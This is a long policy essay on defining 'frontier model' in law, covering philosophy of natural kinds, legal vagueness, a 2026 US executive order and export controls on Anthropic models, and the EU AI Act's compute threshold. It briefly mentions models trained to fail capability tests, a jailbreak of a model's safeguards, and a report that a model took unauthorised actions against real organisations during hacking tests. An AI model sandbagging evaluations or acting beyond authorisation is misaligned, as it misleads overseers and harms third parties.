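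Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, described natural kinds as classes whose usual features are "held together" by deep-lying mechanisms. In the late 1980s Richard Boyd, another American philosopher, developed an account that keeps the mechanism but does not require every member to share an essence. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, calls these kinds homeostatic property clusters. Something makes their properties tend to occur together, though a particular member may lack any one of them.

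Biological species are the standard example, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* uses them to introduce the view. Tigers tend to have stripes, walk on four legs and eat meat because they descend from common ancestors and breed with one another. A white tiger with three legs is still a tiger. Unlike family resemblance alone, this account explains why the likenesses exist and why some of them can be predicted from others. Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, called it "the best recent contribution to the doctrine of natural kinds". Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, disputes it as a general theory, arguing that some natural kinds are not clusters of this sort and that some such clusters are not natural kinds.

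Of the philosophical accounts, Boyd's fits AI models best. A large training run on broad data tends to make a model better at programming, mathematics and translation together, so "highly capable general-purpose model" seems to be a real cluster with a common cause. That would explain why a compute threshold works at all, because compute is part of the cause and helps predict the model's capabilities. It also explains why the threshold should fail for distilled models, which can have many of the same capabilities without the expensive training run that usually produces them.

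But a cluster of capabilities has no natural boundary. Tigers and lions rarely interbreed in nature, which keeps them distinct. Nothing similar separates the seventh-best AI model from the eighth, so someone has to choose a cut-off, either a fixed level of capability or a place in the ranking.

Hacking raises another difficulty because he resists extending natural kinds to kinds of people. In other work, he argued that people change their behaviour when others classify them, so the classification may stop fitting. A tiger can't change its features to avoid a hunting regulation, but an AI developer can drop a tool or cut short a training run to keep a model out of a regulated category.

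### Why agreed examples expire

"Most advanced" works like "tallest". The tallest child in a family may be Anna one year and Ben the next, and nobody will have changed the meaning of the word. "Frontier model", in its ordinary sense, changes its members in the same way. The contrast with gold is easier to see when both are written out:

x is gold at time t if x has the same structure as the original samples

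x is a frontier model at time t if x is among the most capable general-purpose models at t

Unlike the rule for gold, the rule for frontier models does not refer to the original samples. Putnam considers a similar rule for "water", with possible worlds in place of dates, where the word would mean whatever liquid plays the part of water in each world. He rejects it because XYZ would then count as water in any world where it filled the lakes, but this kind of rule is the right one for "frontier model".

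Agreed examples of frontier models go out of date, unlike the jeweller's gold sample. GPT-4 was a clear example when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but an official who still compared models with it in 2026 would cover many that nobody considered frontier. Officials who identify frontier models by comparing them with known examples therefore need a dated list that someone keeps revising.

A law can also fix the comparison to a particular year, as the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 did by referring to the performance of 2024 models. Suppose the best model scores 60 on some test in 2024, 75 in 2025 and 90 in 2026. A rule that covers every model within ten points of the best stops covering the 2024 model in 2025. A rule with the threshold fixed at 60 still covers it in 2026, along with a cheap new model that scores 62.

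The better rule depends on the danger. If a model that scores 60 can help someone sabotage a water supply, it can help just as much after a competitor releases a more capable model, so the frozen rule makes more sense. The relative rule suits a government worried about dangers nobody has seen yet, because new capabilities will probably appear first in the leading models. The EU act's test for "high-impact capabilities" is relative because it refers to the most advanced models.

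Ranking also requires putting models in a single order, but one model may lead in programming and another in biology. Officials who weight those subjects differently will produce different lists from the same scores.

### Parks, employees and obscene films

Courts can't leave borderline cases unresolved, so legal theorists have had to explain how judges decide them. In a 1958 article, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule obviously applies to a car, but it is less clear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart said that a general word has a core of settled meaning, without which rules could not guide anyone, and a penumbra of debatable cases around it. In 1975, Rosch and Mervis used a list that ranked car first among vehicles, bicycle seventh, airplane eighth and skates eighteenth,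 roughly as one would expect from Hart's distinction.

Hart argued that in the penumbra a judge can't deduce the answer from the word alone and has to consider what the rule is for. *The Concept of Law* (1961) adds that better drafting won't remove the problem. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in an unforeseen case until it comes up. People who banned vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have considered how much quiet they would give up for a child in an electric toy car. Legislators who wrote definitions with large chatbots in mind may likewise not have decided whether the law should cover a small model that is expert only in virology.

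The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart in the same year with a case from the core. Some veterans want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe the rule was meant to keep it out. Fuller argued that a rule's purpose matters even when nobody doubts what its words cover. A leading AI model that a museum keeps on a disconnected drive would raise much the same question.

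The core of Hart's rule is stable, since a car will still be a vehicle in 50 years. Even the core of "frontier model" changes over time, so a judge's ten-year-old precedent about which model was clearly covered would be out of date.

German legal theorists call a category that judges apply by overall fit a "type". Karl Larenz, in a textbook on legal method first published in 1960, distinguished types from concepts. A concept has a fixed list of features, and a case falls under it only if all of them are present. The features of a type can be present to different degrees, and a strong one can make up for a weak or missing one. The judge compares the case as a whole with the type as a whole.

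For example, the German social insurance code mentions working under instructions and being part of someone else's organisation as signs that a person is an employee. Courts weigh these together with other facts, such as who bears the business risk, and no single fact decides every case. The features matter because they indicate the dependence that social insurance protects people against. This partly answers the objection that anything resembles anything else, since judges can use the purpose of the law to decide which resemblances count.

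The "overall assessment" in Recital 111 of the EU AI Act has a similar form. Officials may not do it as well as a German social court, because they have very few past cases to compare, while those courts have decades of employment cases.

Larenz had been a prominent legal theorist in Nazi Germany, and the legal scholar Bernd Rüthers later argued that flexible categories helped judges of that period read Nazi ideology into statutes that predated the regime. Judges can use the method to advance a bad purpose as easily as a good one, because it allows them to take account of whatever purpose a law is taken to have.

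The best-known defence of recognition comes from the US Supreme Court. Ohio had convicted and fined Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager, for showing the French film *Les Amants*. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964) the Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three, but the six disagreed on the reasons. Justice Potter Stewart argued that the Constitution let states punish only hard-core pornography. He did not try to define it and doubted that he ever could. "But I know it when I see it," he wrote, "and the motion picture involved in this case is not that."

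Justice Stewart wrote "I know it when I see it" when he voted to reverse an obscenity conviction, though people usually quote the line as a joke or as an example of arbitrary power. A judge needs much less precision to reverse a conviction because a film is plainly outside the category than to uphold one because the film is inside it.

The Court had trouble with this approach. For several years no test had the support of a majority, so the justices looked at the disputed material themselves and reversed a conviction whenever at least five of them, each using a personal standard, thought the material was not obscene. By 1973 they had decided more than 30 cases this way, usually without explanation, so lower courts learned the results but very little about how to decide the next case.

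In *Miller v. California* (1973), five of the nine justices finally agreed on a test, under which a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions. First, the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex. Second, the work shows, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines. Third, the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

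The test gave publishers specific conditions to argue about and made the states write down what conduct they meant. It still relied on recognition, because "patently offensive" and "serious" call for judgement. A year later, in *Jenkins v. Georgia*, the Court considered the conviction of a cinema manager who had shown *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream Hollywood film. The justices watched it and could now name the condition it failed, because they concluded that no jury could properly find it patently offensive.

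A law on frontier models could use this structure by naming the specific capabilities that count and leaving officials to judge whether a model has them to a serious degree. Executive Order 14409 follows this structure only partly, because it names cyber capabilities without defining them.

### From sorting cases to imposing penalties

There is good evidence that people can often sort typical cases competently without a definition. The evidence is weaker for intermediate cases. *Natural categories* (1978) found that people disagree about these with one another and even with their own earlier answers. Most disputes over a frontier law will involve intermediate cases, because developers of the most famous models already know that the law is aimed at them.

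Even a competent judgement that something belongs to a kind does not always justify a penalty. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had transported a stolen aeroplane. He had been convicted under a law about stolen motor vehicles, which covered cars, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that one could call an aeroplane a vehicle. But the word usually brings to mind something that runs on land, and Holmes thought that people deserved fair warning before the state punished them.

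German law draws a similar line. The constitution allows punishment only if a law defined the offence before the act, and criminal courts may not extend a statute by analogy to a defendant's disadvantage. Judges have more freedom to reason by overall resemblance when deciding who must pay social insurance than when deciding who is guilty of a crime. American courts go further and treat excessive vagueness as a constitutional defect in itself.

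Stewart's own views also changed, and by 1973 he apparently no longer thought that knowing obscenity when he saw it was enough. On the day the Court announced the *Miller* test that year, he joined Justice William Brennan's dissent in a companion case. Brennan had concluded that no available definition of obscenity was clear enough to give fair notice, and that governments should therefore stop suppressing such material for consenting adults.

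Whether recognition without a definition is fair depends largely on what officials do next. The parent in Wittgenstein's example uses the word "game" properly when they say they didn't mean dice, but docking the babysitter's pay would be harsh unless they had ruled out dice beforehand. An official who names a model and tells its developer before any duties begin has given that warning in time. The developer may still want to know why the official chose its model and not a rival's.

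## The case for letting officials designate models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had greatly improved at cybersecurity, a skill that can help a defender repair software or a criminal break into it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, traces Executive Order 14409 to this announcement. Officials can't tell from a compute threshold that a model has become much better at hacking.

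Designation is an official decision that the law covers a named model or company. Its main attraction is that officials can test a model before designating it, so they don't have to predict its abilities when they draft the law.

A model can also become more dangerous with no further training. In a letter to the White House in May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a policy nonprofit in Washington, pointed out that leading systems get their abilities from a combination of the underlying model, computing power and scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a working attack each time it tries, and its scaffolding lets it try 300 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

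1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are never fully independent and the real figure would be lower. But the training compute is the same whether the model tries once or 300 times, while testing the model with its tools would reveal the difference.

Officials can also underestimate a model if they test it with one set of tools and someone builds better ones a month later. Americans for Responsible Innovation treated this as a reason to choose which developers to review, rather than which models.

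### What secrecy protects

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. The test followed a published routine, so the engineers knew what the software should look for.

A developer that knew the exact tasks in a hacking test could also train its model to fail them while keeping most of its skill at others, and the law would then miss a capable model. Even when developers are honest, published test questions tend to end up in training data. A model that remembers the answers may score well without being much good at hacking, and the law would then cover it unnecessarily. Nobody knows how often developers would cheat, because governments have barely begun to use capability tests as thresholds.

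Some tests are also dangerous to publish. A realistic hacking test might use unfixed flaws in widely used software, along with working attacks to compare the model's answers with. Publishing the test would give those attacks to everyone. Testers can use old flaws instead, but the model's training data may have included descriptions of them.

These arguments justify only partial secrecy. Exam boards keep the questions secret until the day of the exam, but they publish the syllabus, and students can find out what mark they needed to pass. The government could likewise keep its hacking tasks secret but publish the kinds of skill it tests and who does the marking. It is less clear whether it should publish the passing score. A developer that doesn't know the questions would struggle to land just below a published score, though it might manage after several attempts. A foreign intelligence service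 would probably like to know what level of skill worries the National Security Agency (NSA).

### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a process, which works roughly like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified way of measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models.
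2. The NSA director decides what threshold makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
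5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The section ends by stating that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Just Security, a legal website, argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute anyway.

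Under the order, officials use a hidden threshold as well as their own judgement, whereas Justice Stewart relied only on recognising obscenity when he saw it. Because there is a threshold, two developers whose models get the same result should receive the same decision.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that this is a sturdier basis for reviewing models than the one in President Biden's 2023 order. A good benchmark would measure capability directly instead of inferring it from compute, though capability is still a proxy for risk. But it would do this only for hacking, so a model that was brilliant at virology and poor at programming could stay below the benchmark's threshold.

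Officials use their judgement when they choose the tasks, set the threshold and decide when to change either. The order requires them to "develop and maintain" the process, so they can make the test harder or easier without waiting for Congress.

The order is less clear about who decides that a particular model has crossed the threshold. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director immediately after mentioning the threshold, so the phrase seems to mean the choice of threshold. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the fact sheet that accompanied the order, describes a process "against which industry may assess their models". That sounds more like developers testing their own models than officials judging each one. The arrangement could work either way, but a company that disagreed with a result would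 want to know who was responsible for it.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework for voluntary reviews had been ready by the 1 August deadline. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the administration decided not to publish it.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with a White House meeting held the next day. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework applies to models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national-security risks. A model is closed if its developer doesn't let the public download its weights, the numbers set during training. One of Nolan's sources said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined.

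If the report is right, the framework is vaguer than the order it carries out. The order calls for a measured threshold of cyber capability, while the framework's "national-security risk" could also include biological weapons or help with espionage. The classified threshold may define the term more precisely, but outsiders, and apparently some insiders, can't tell whether it does.

A model also seems to need all three features to be reviewed, so an older closed model that can still hack into a bank might not qualify because it is no longer "state-of-the-art".

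The exclusion of open models is harder to defend. Nolan notes that it leaves out the downloadable models that worry Washington most, those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Anyone who downloads a model can try to strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. There is a practical excuse for leaving out Chinese companies, since they are unlikely to lend the NSA an unreleased model and the agency can download an open one once it is out. But that excuse doesn't cover American developers of open models, who might well agree to an early review.

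The framework reportedly asks companies to submit covered models when they are almost ready to launch. Officials from several agencies would review the models in secure facilities that log all access, and the companies' own employees would have only limited use of them in the meantime. A review of a nearly finished model should be more accurate than one based on an early version, but it comes too late to help a company decide whether to train the model.

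### Who objects, and the administration's answer

Smaller companies trying to catch up with the leaders may be glad to avoid a review. Others told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. Companies working on open models didn't know whether they could submit one for review.

Accounts differ on how far officials consulted these companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that several smaller firms attended the August meeting alongside Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. By September, Stan (2026) was reporting in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of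 its preview.

Rocco, in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, comparing the framework's secrecy unfavourably with bank regulation. Carson argued that outside auditors know what counts as a violation at a bank, and customers know that someone holds the bank to strong standards. The comparison works well for the framework's rules and procedures but less well for its test tasks, because publishing those could help someone do harm, while publishing a bank's capital requirements doesn't.

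The group seems to accept this distinction. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter to the president from 28 organisations. The signatories accepted that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions of the framework, but asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that sharing the document only with the largest companies could help them shape the rules and entrench their models.

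The signatories included Public Citizen on the left, Americans for Prosperity on the right, and the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, had already complained in August of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", and predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Publication would help with both Thierer's fear that officials will use unwritten rules to demand too much and Carson's wish for outsiders to be able to check that the rules are strict enough.

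The administration's main answer is that the scheme is voluntary. In its fact sheet, it promises to partner with industry and denies any interest in "picking winners and losers". On secrecy, the official who confirmed the framework's completion told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official also said the government was talking to many more companies than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three that had commented on a draft.

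This is a weak reply to the September letter. There are good security reasons to classify a hacking test, but the framework isn't classified, and the official gave no reason for withholding it. A smaller developer that has never seen the framework can't be expected to feel reassured that it's optional.

### What changed after August

In mid-October, Conner still listed who had access to the framework as an open question. The administration reached a separate, more public agreement with the largest companies. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 29 September the companies promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.

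That accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now each agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January. All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish.

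The accord applies to the companies that signed it, so it needs no definition of a frontier model. It doesn't show which of their models the June order covers.

### Two models under export control

On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two of its models. The department designated the models by name and did not publish any test that they had met.

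American export controls usually work from a public list. The Commerce Department assigns products and technologies to numbered categories, and exporters look up their own. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can bypass the list by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies it that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The letters often come before a broader public restriction.

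Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter named Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public, and the more capable Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched both on 9 June, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. The licence requirement applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. It covered those in the United States because releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

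The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about items that might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that concern, but finds no precedent for using it to restrict every foreigner in every country. On its face, the requirement covered even Canadians using the models for routine office work.

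It is also doubtful that using a chatbot involves an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Its best reply may be that someone who collects enough answers can train a similar model (distillation). But the export rules don't treat releasing a program in machine-readable form as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By that reasoning, the possibility of copying a model from its answers shouldn't make using it an export either. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued over the directive on 23 June.

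Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It had no reliable way to separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration, which it described as asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that the flaws were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

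Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The more capable model therefore returned first, for organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, while the public-facing Fable 5 remained unavailable. This order makes much more sense if officials were worried about who could use the models than if they thought the models too dangerous for anyone.

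On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic in another letter that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers regained access from 1 July. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to take steps to limit abuse of Fable's cyber capabilities. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what the company had changed.

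### Fast, exact and hard to check

Naming the models was fast. Both went offline the day the letter arrived, three days after launch, while officials needed two months to complete the framework. If the danger had been as bad as officials feared, a two-month delay could have mattered a great deal. But lifting the controls took 18 days, during which a product that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people was unavailable.

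The letter was also exact about which models it covered, so Anthropic did not have to estimate computing operations or judge whether Fable was state of the art. But it set no standard that a rival could follow to avoid the same treatment, or that Anthropic could use to plan its next release. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, either the department had missed a model or the flaws were not its real reason for acting.

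On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and the model came out the next day. OpenAI had received no public order, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the limited launch as "bad news". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites this episode and Anthropic's as confirmation that a nominally voluntary programme had become compulsory approval. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, reached the same view. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for caution, but it probably also considered what had just happened to Anthropic.

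It is hard to judge whether the Commerce Department made a mistake. The quick reversal is equally consistent with a misunderstanding, as Anthropic believes it was, and with officials finding a real weakness and lifting the controls once Anthropic had dealt with it. The Center for American Progress, which is very critical of the administration, concedes that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate. Later evidence suggests that caution about the model was reasonable. In July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during hacking tests, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. The institute had switched off key safeguards and given the models internet access, so this isn't evidence that Fable's safeguards were weak in June.

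If there had been a published criterion, outsiders could at least have asked whether Fable met it. The European Commission can also designate models, but it has to refer to criteria in the EU act. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could move closer to the EU's approach. Once officials have worked out which technical features concern them, they could publish a control in a temporary category that the export rules reserve for new technologies. Naming a model would then be an emergency measure, in force only until a general rule was ready. In June the department withdrew the licence requirement without publishing a general rule.

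## The case for combining a number with official judgement

Many schools admit children who turn five by a set date. Some also let the head teacher admit a child who is a few weeks too young but obviously ready, or hold back one who is old enough but not ready. Most parents can tell from a birth certificate whether their child can start, and the head teacher only has to consider the few children for whom the date gives a bad result.

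The EU AI Act combines a number with official judgement to define its strictest category, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Training compute above 10^25 FLOP normally puts a model in the category, but its developer can try to persuade the European Commission that it doesn't belong there. The Commission can also add models below the threshold. The threshold is therefore neither necessary nor strictly sufficient for coverage, although *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes it as sufficient but not necessary.

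For supporters of a mixed threshold, the main attraction is that developers can still do the calculation before training, and officials can still deal with a model that the calculation misclassifies.

### The number as evidence

Article 51 of the act, in the European Commission's text, gives two ways for a model to enter the category. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The evidence for these is to come from "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The second is for the Commission to decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The "or" between capabilities and impact seems to mean that a model of fairly ordinary ability could qualify if enough European businesses came to depend on it.

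Exceeding the 10^25 figure is only evidence that a model has high-impact capabilities. It creates a rebuttable presumption, so the law treats the model as covered unless its developer shows that it should not be. English courts can similarly presume that someone missing for seven years is dead. This lets the family settle the estate, but the presumption ends if the person turns out to be alive.

Because the number is only evidence, the Commission can change it without changing the definition. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold and add benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary. It would do so through a delegated act, a regulation it can adopt without a full new law. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, although some people want the Commission to raise it.

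### An expensive model with mediocre results

Suppose a company plans a model called Heron, with 200 billion active parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.67 × 10^13) ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The company's estimate is twice the threshold. The company settles its plan on 1 March, so it has to notify the European Commission by 15 March, before training begins. The Commission asks for the estimate to two significant figures, with a description of how the company reached it.

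Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company can enclose arguments that Heron "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the most direct argument is that Heron won't have such capabilities. The company can support this with test scores forecast from smaller models and with details of Heron's design, data and expected tools. But the argument is awkward to make in March, because the computing alone would cost about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour, and few companies would spend that on a model they expected to be mediocre.

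Training starts on 1 May and runs at a steady rate until the end of July. In mid-June Heron's training passes 10^25 operations, and the heavier duties begin. The company now has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

In August the finished model scores 58 on a test where the leading models score about 90. The company sends the result to the European Commission. Article 52 mentions only arguments submitted with the notification, but the Commission has said in answers to developers' questions that it may also consider later information.

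The company has to prove its case. The European Commission will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, a test that seems fairly hard to meet. It will also consider how far Heron's compute exceeds the threshold. Twice the threshold is weak evidence of a leading model if the leaders use 50 times the threshold, so Heron's poor test scores would probably count for more. The Commission gives reasons whether it accepts or refuses the company's case. If it intends to refuse, it must first send the company a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the Commission's file.

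If the Commission accepts the arguments on 1 October, Heron leaves the category that day. By then the company will have been subject to the duties for three and a half months, because contesting them does not suspend them. If the company later improves Heron enough to undermine the decision, it has to notify the Commission again. The Commission could also designate Heron later on other grounds.

The word "exceptionally" may become inaccurate. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to train models like Heron, and requests to leave the category could become routine. Officials would then have to read a file on each mediocre model, although the number was supposed to spare them that work.

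### A cheaper model that matches the leaders

Another company trains a model called Wren on the same number of tokens, but with only 60 billion active parameters. Training takes about 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so Wren would be below the threshold even if the true figure were 30% higher. When the company releases Wren on 1 May, it matches the leading models on most tests because of better data and training methods.

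Under the wording of the act, Wren already looks like a systemic-risk model, because its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the European Commission when its model meets that condition. But the Commission says in its guidance that it does not expect developers of models below 10^25 to notify it, or to take on the extra duties, unless it has designated their model. This sensibly spares small companies from having to compare everything they make with the best models in the world. It also means that below 10^25, a model's capabilities have little practical effect on its developer's duties until the Commission acts. The guidance is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the act differently.

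So nobody has to tell the Commission about Wren. Officials may notice it themselves, or the act's scientific panel, for which the Commission has recruited 60 independent experts, may send them a "qualified alert". An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, according to SpringLex's copy of the panel's rules, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel has to explain its reasons and, according to *Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, include the developer's point of contact. The Commission may then investigate.

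To designate Wren, the Commission would have to consider the seven factors in the act's Annex XIII, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Some are much easier to measure than others:

| Annex XIII factor | How far it can be measured |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Exactly, though often only the developer knows it |
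| Quality or size of the training data | Size in tokens, but quality has no agreed unit |
| Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy | Approximately, from the developer's records |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | The types are easy to list, while the state of the art needs judgement |
| Benchmarks and other evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Test scores are numbers, but autonomy and adaptability depend heavily on the choice of test |
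| Impact on the EU market through reach | Partly, since 10,000 registered business users in the EU create a presumption |
| Number of registered end users | Exactly for an online service, but people who download an open model may never register |

Only the row on benchmarks and evaluations mainly concerns the model's performance. If officials counted factors for and against, Wren might not be covered, because it is small and cheap and at first has few users. But the act calls for an "overall assessment", which lets officials give most weight to Wren's test results. The European Commission has also said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which would matter if Wren were good at working alone for hours.

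If the Commission designates Wren on 1 October, the duties apply from when it informs the company, not from May. From the following April, the company can ask for a reassessment, but it needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, such as rivals releasing much better models. An argument that the Commission was wrong from the start would not be new, so the company would need to make that argument in court.

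The number therefore determines who has to act first and who bears the consequences while a model's status is in doubt. Heron's developer carried duties for the three and a half months it spent making its case, while Wren's developer had five months on the market without them, although Wren was much more capable than Heron. Any default will treat some models wrongly at first, and the damage depends on how quickly officials correct the mistake.

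A developer faces harsher treatment under the act if it hides a model above the threshold. The Commission can designate the model when it finds out, and the developer's duties then date from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The developer may also have to pay a fine for failing to notify.

### What the Commission has done so far

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to protection for trade secrets. The Commission's page on the article does not link to one. Its answers to developers' questions and its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* name no model that it has designated and no developer whose arguments it has accepted. The Commission may still have made such decisions. Developers send notifications and requests for reassessment through a confidential platform, so outsiders would not know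 that an argument had succeeded unless the Commission or the developer announced it.

There is better evidence that the Commission knows which companies are above the threshold. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, so the office must have been able to identify them, presumably from the notifications.

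Before August, the office relied on what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". It still prefers these as a first step, and most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, according to the Commission page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Officials may be settling doubtful cases in these talks, in which case the system could be working quite well without published decisions.

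The rules for using judgement have had less attention. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) reported on an internal document that listed the criteria for designating systemic-risk models among the rules the Commission had "de-prioritized". Annex XIII still applies, so the Commission could designate Wren now, but Wren's developer would have only the annex's seven unweighted factors for judging how the decision might go.

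The case for the EU's combination of a numerical threshold and official designation rests mostly on its design. The EU has a longer public record of using a similar combination for large online platforms, but a platform's users and revenue are easier to measure than a model's capabilities.

### Covering what regulators do not yet understand

A mixed threshold can also depend on how much regulators know about a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses adding an "epistemic element" to a definition, so that the law covers models whose capabilities and risks are still unfamiliar. This fits the ordinary meaning of "frontier" as the edge of known territory.

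American chemicals law already does something similar. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps an inventory of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States. Any substance not on the inventory counts as "new", and a company that wants to manufacture it generally has to notify the agency at least 90 days beforehand and wait for its review. Once the review is complete and production has begun, the agency adds the substance to the inventory, and it no longer counts as new.

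An inventory of AI models could work in much the same way. A developer with an unlisted model would give the regulator access, test results and, after release, incident reports. Once the regulator was satisfied that it understood the model, it would add the model to the inventory and the special duties would end. Other developers' models might then qualify more quickly if they were similar enough to the listed one.

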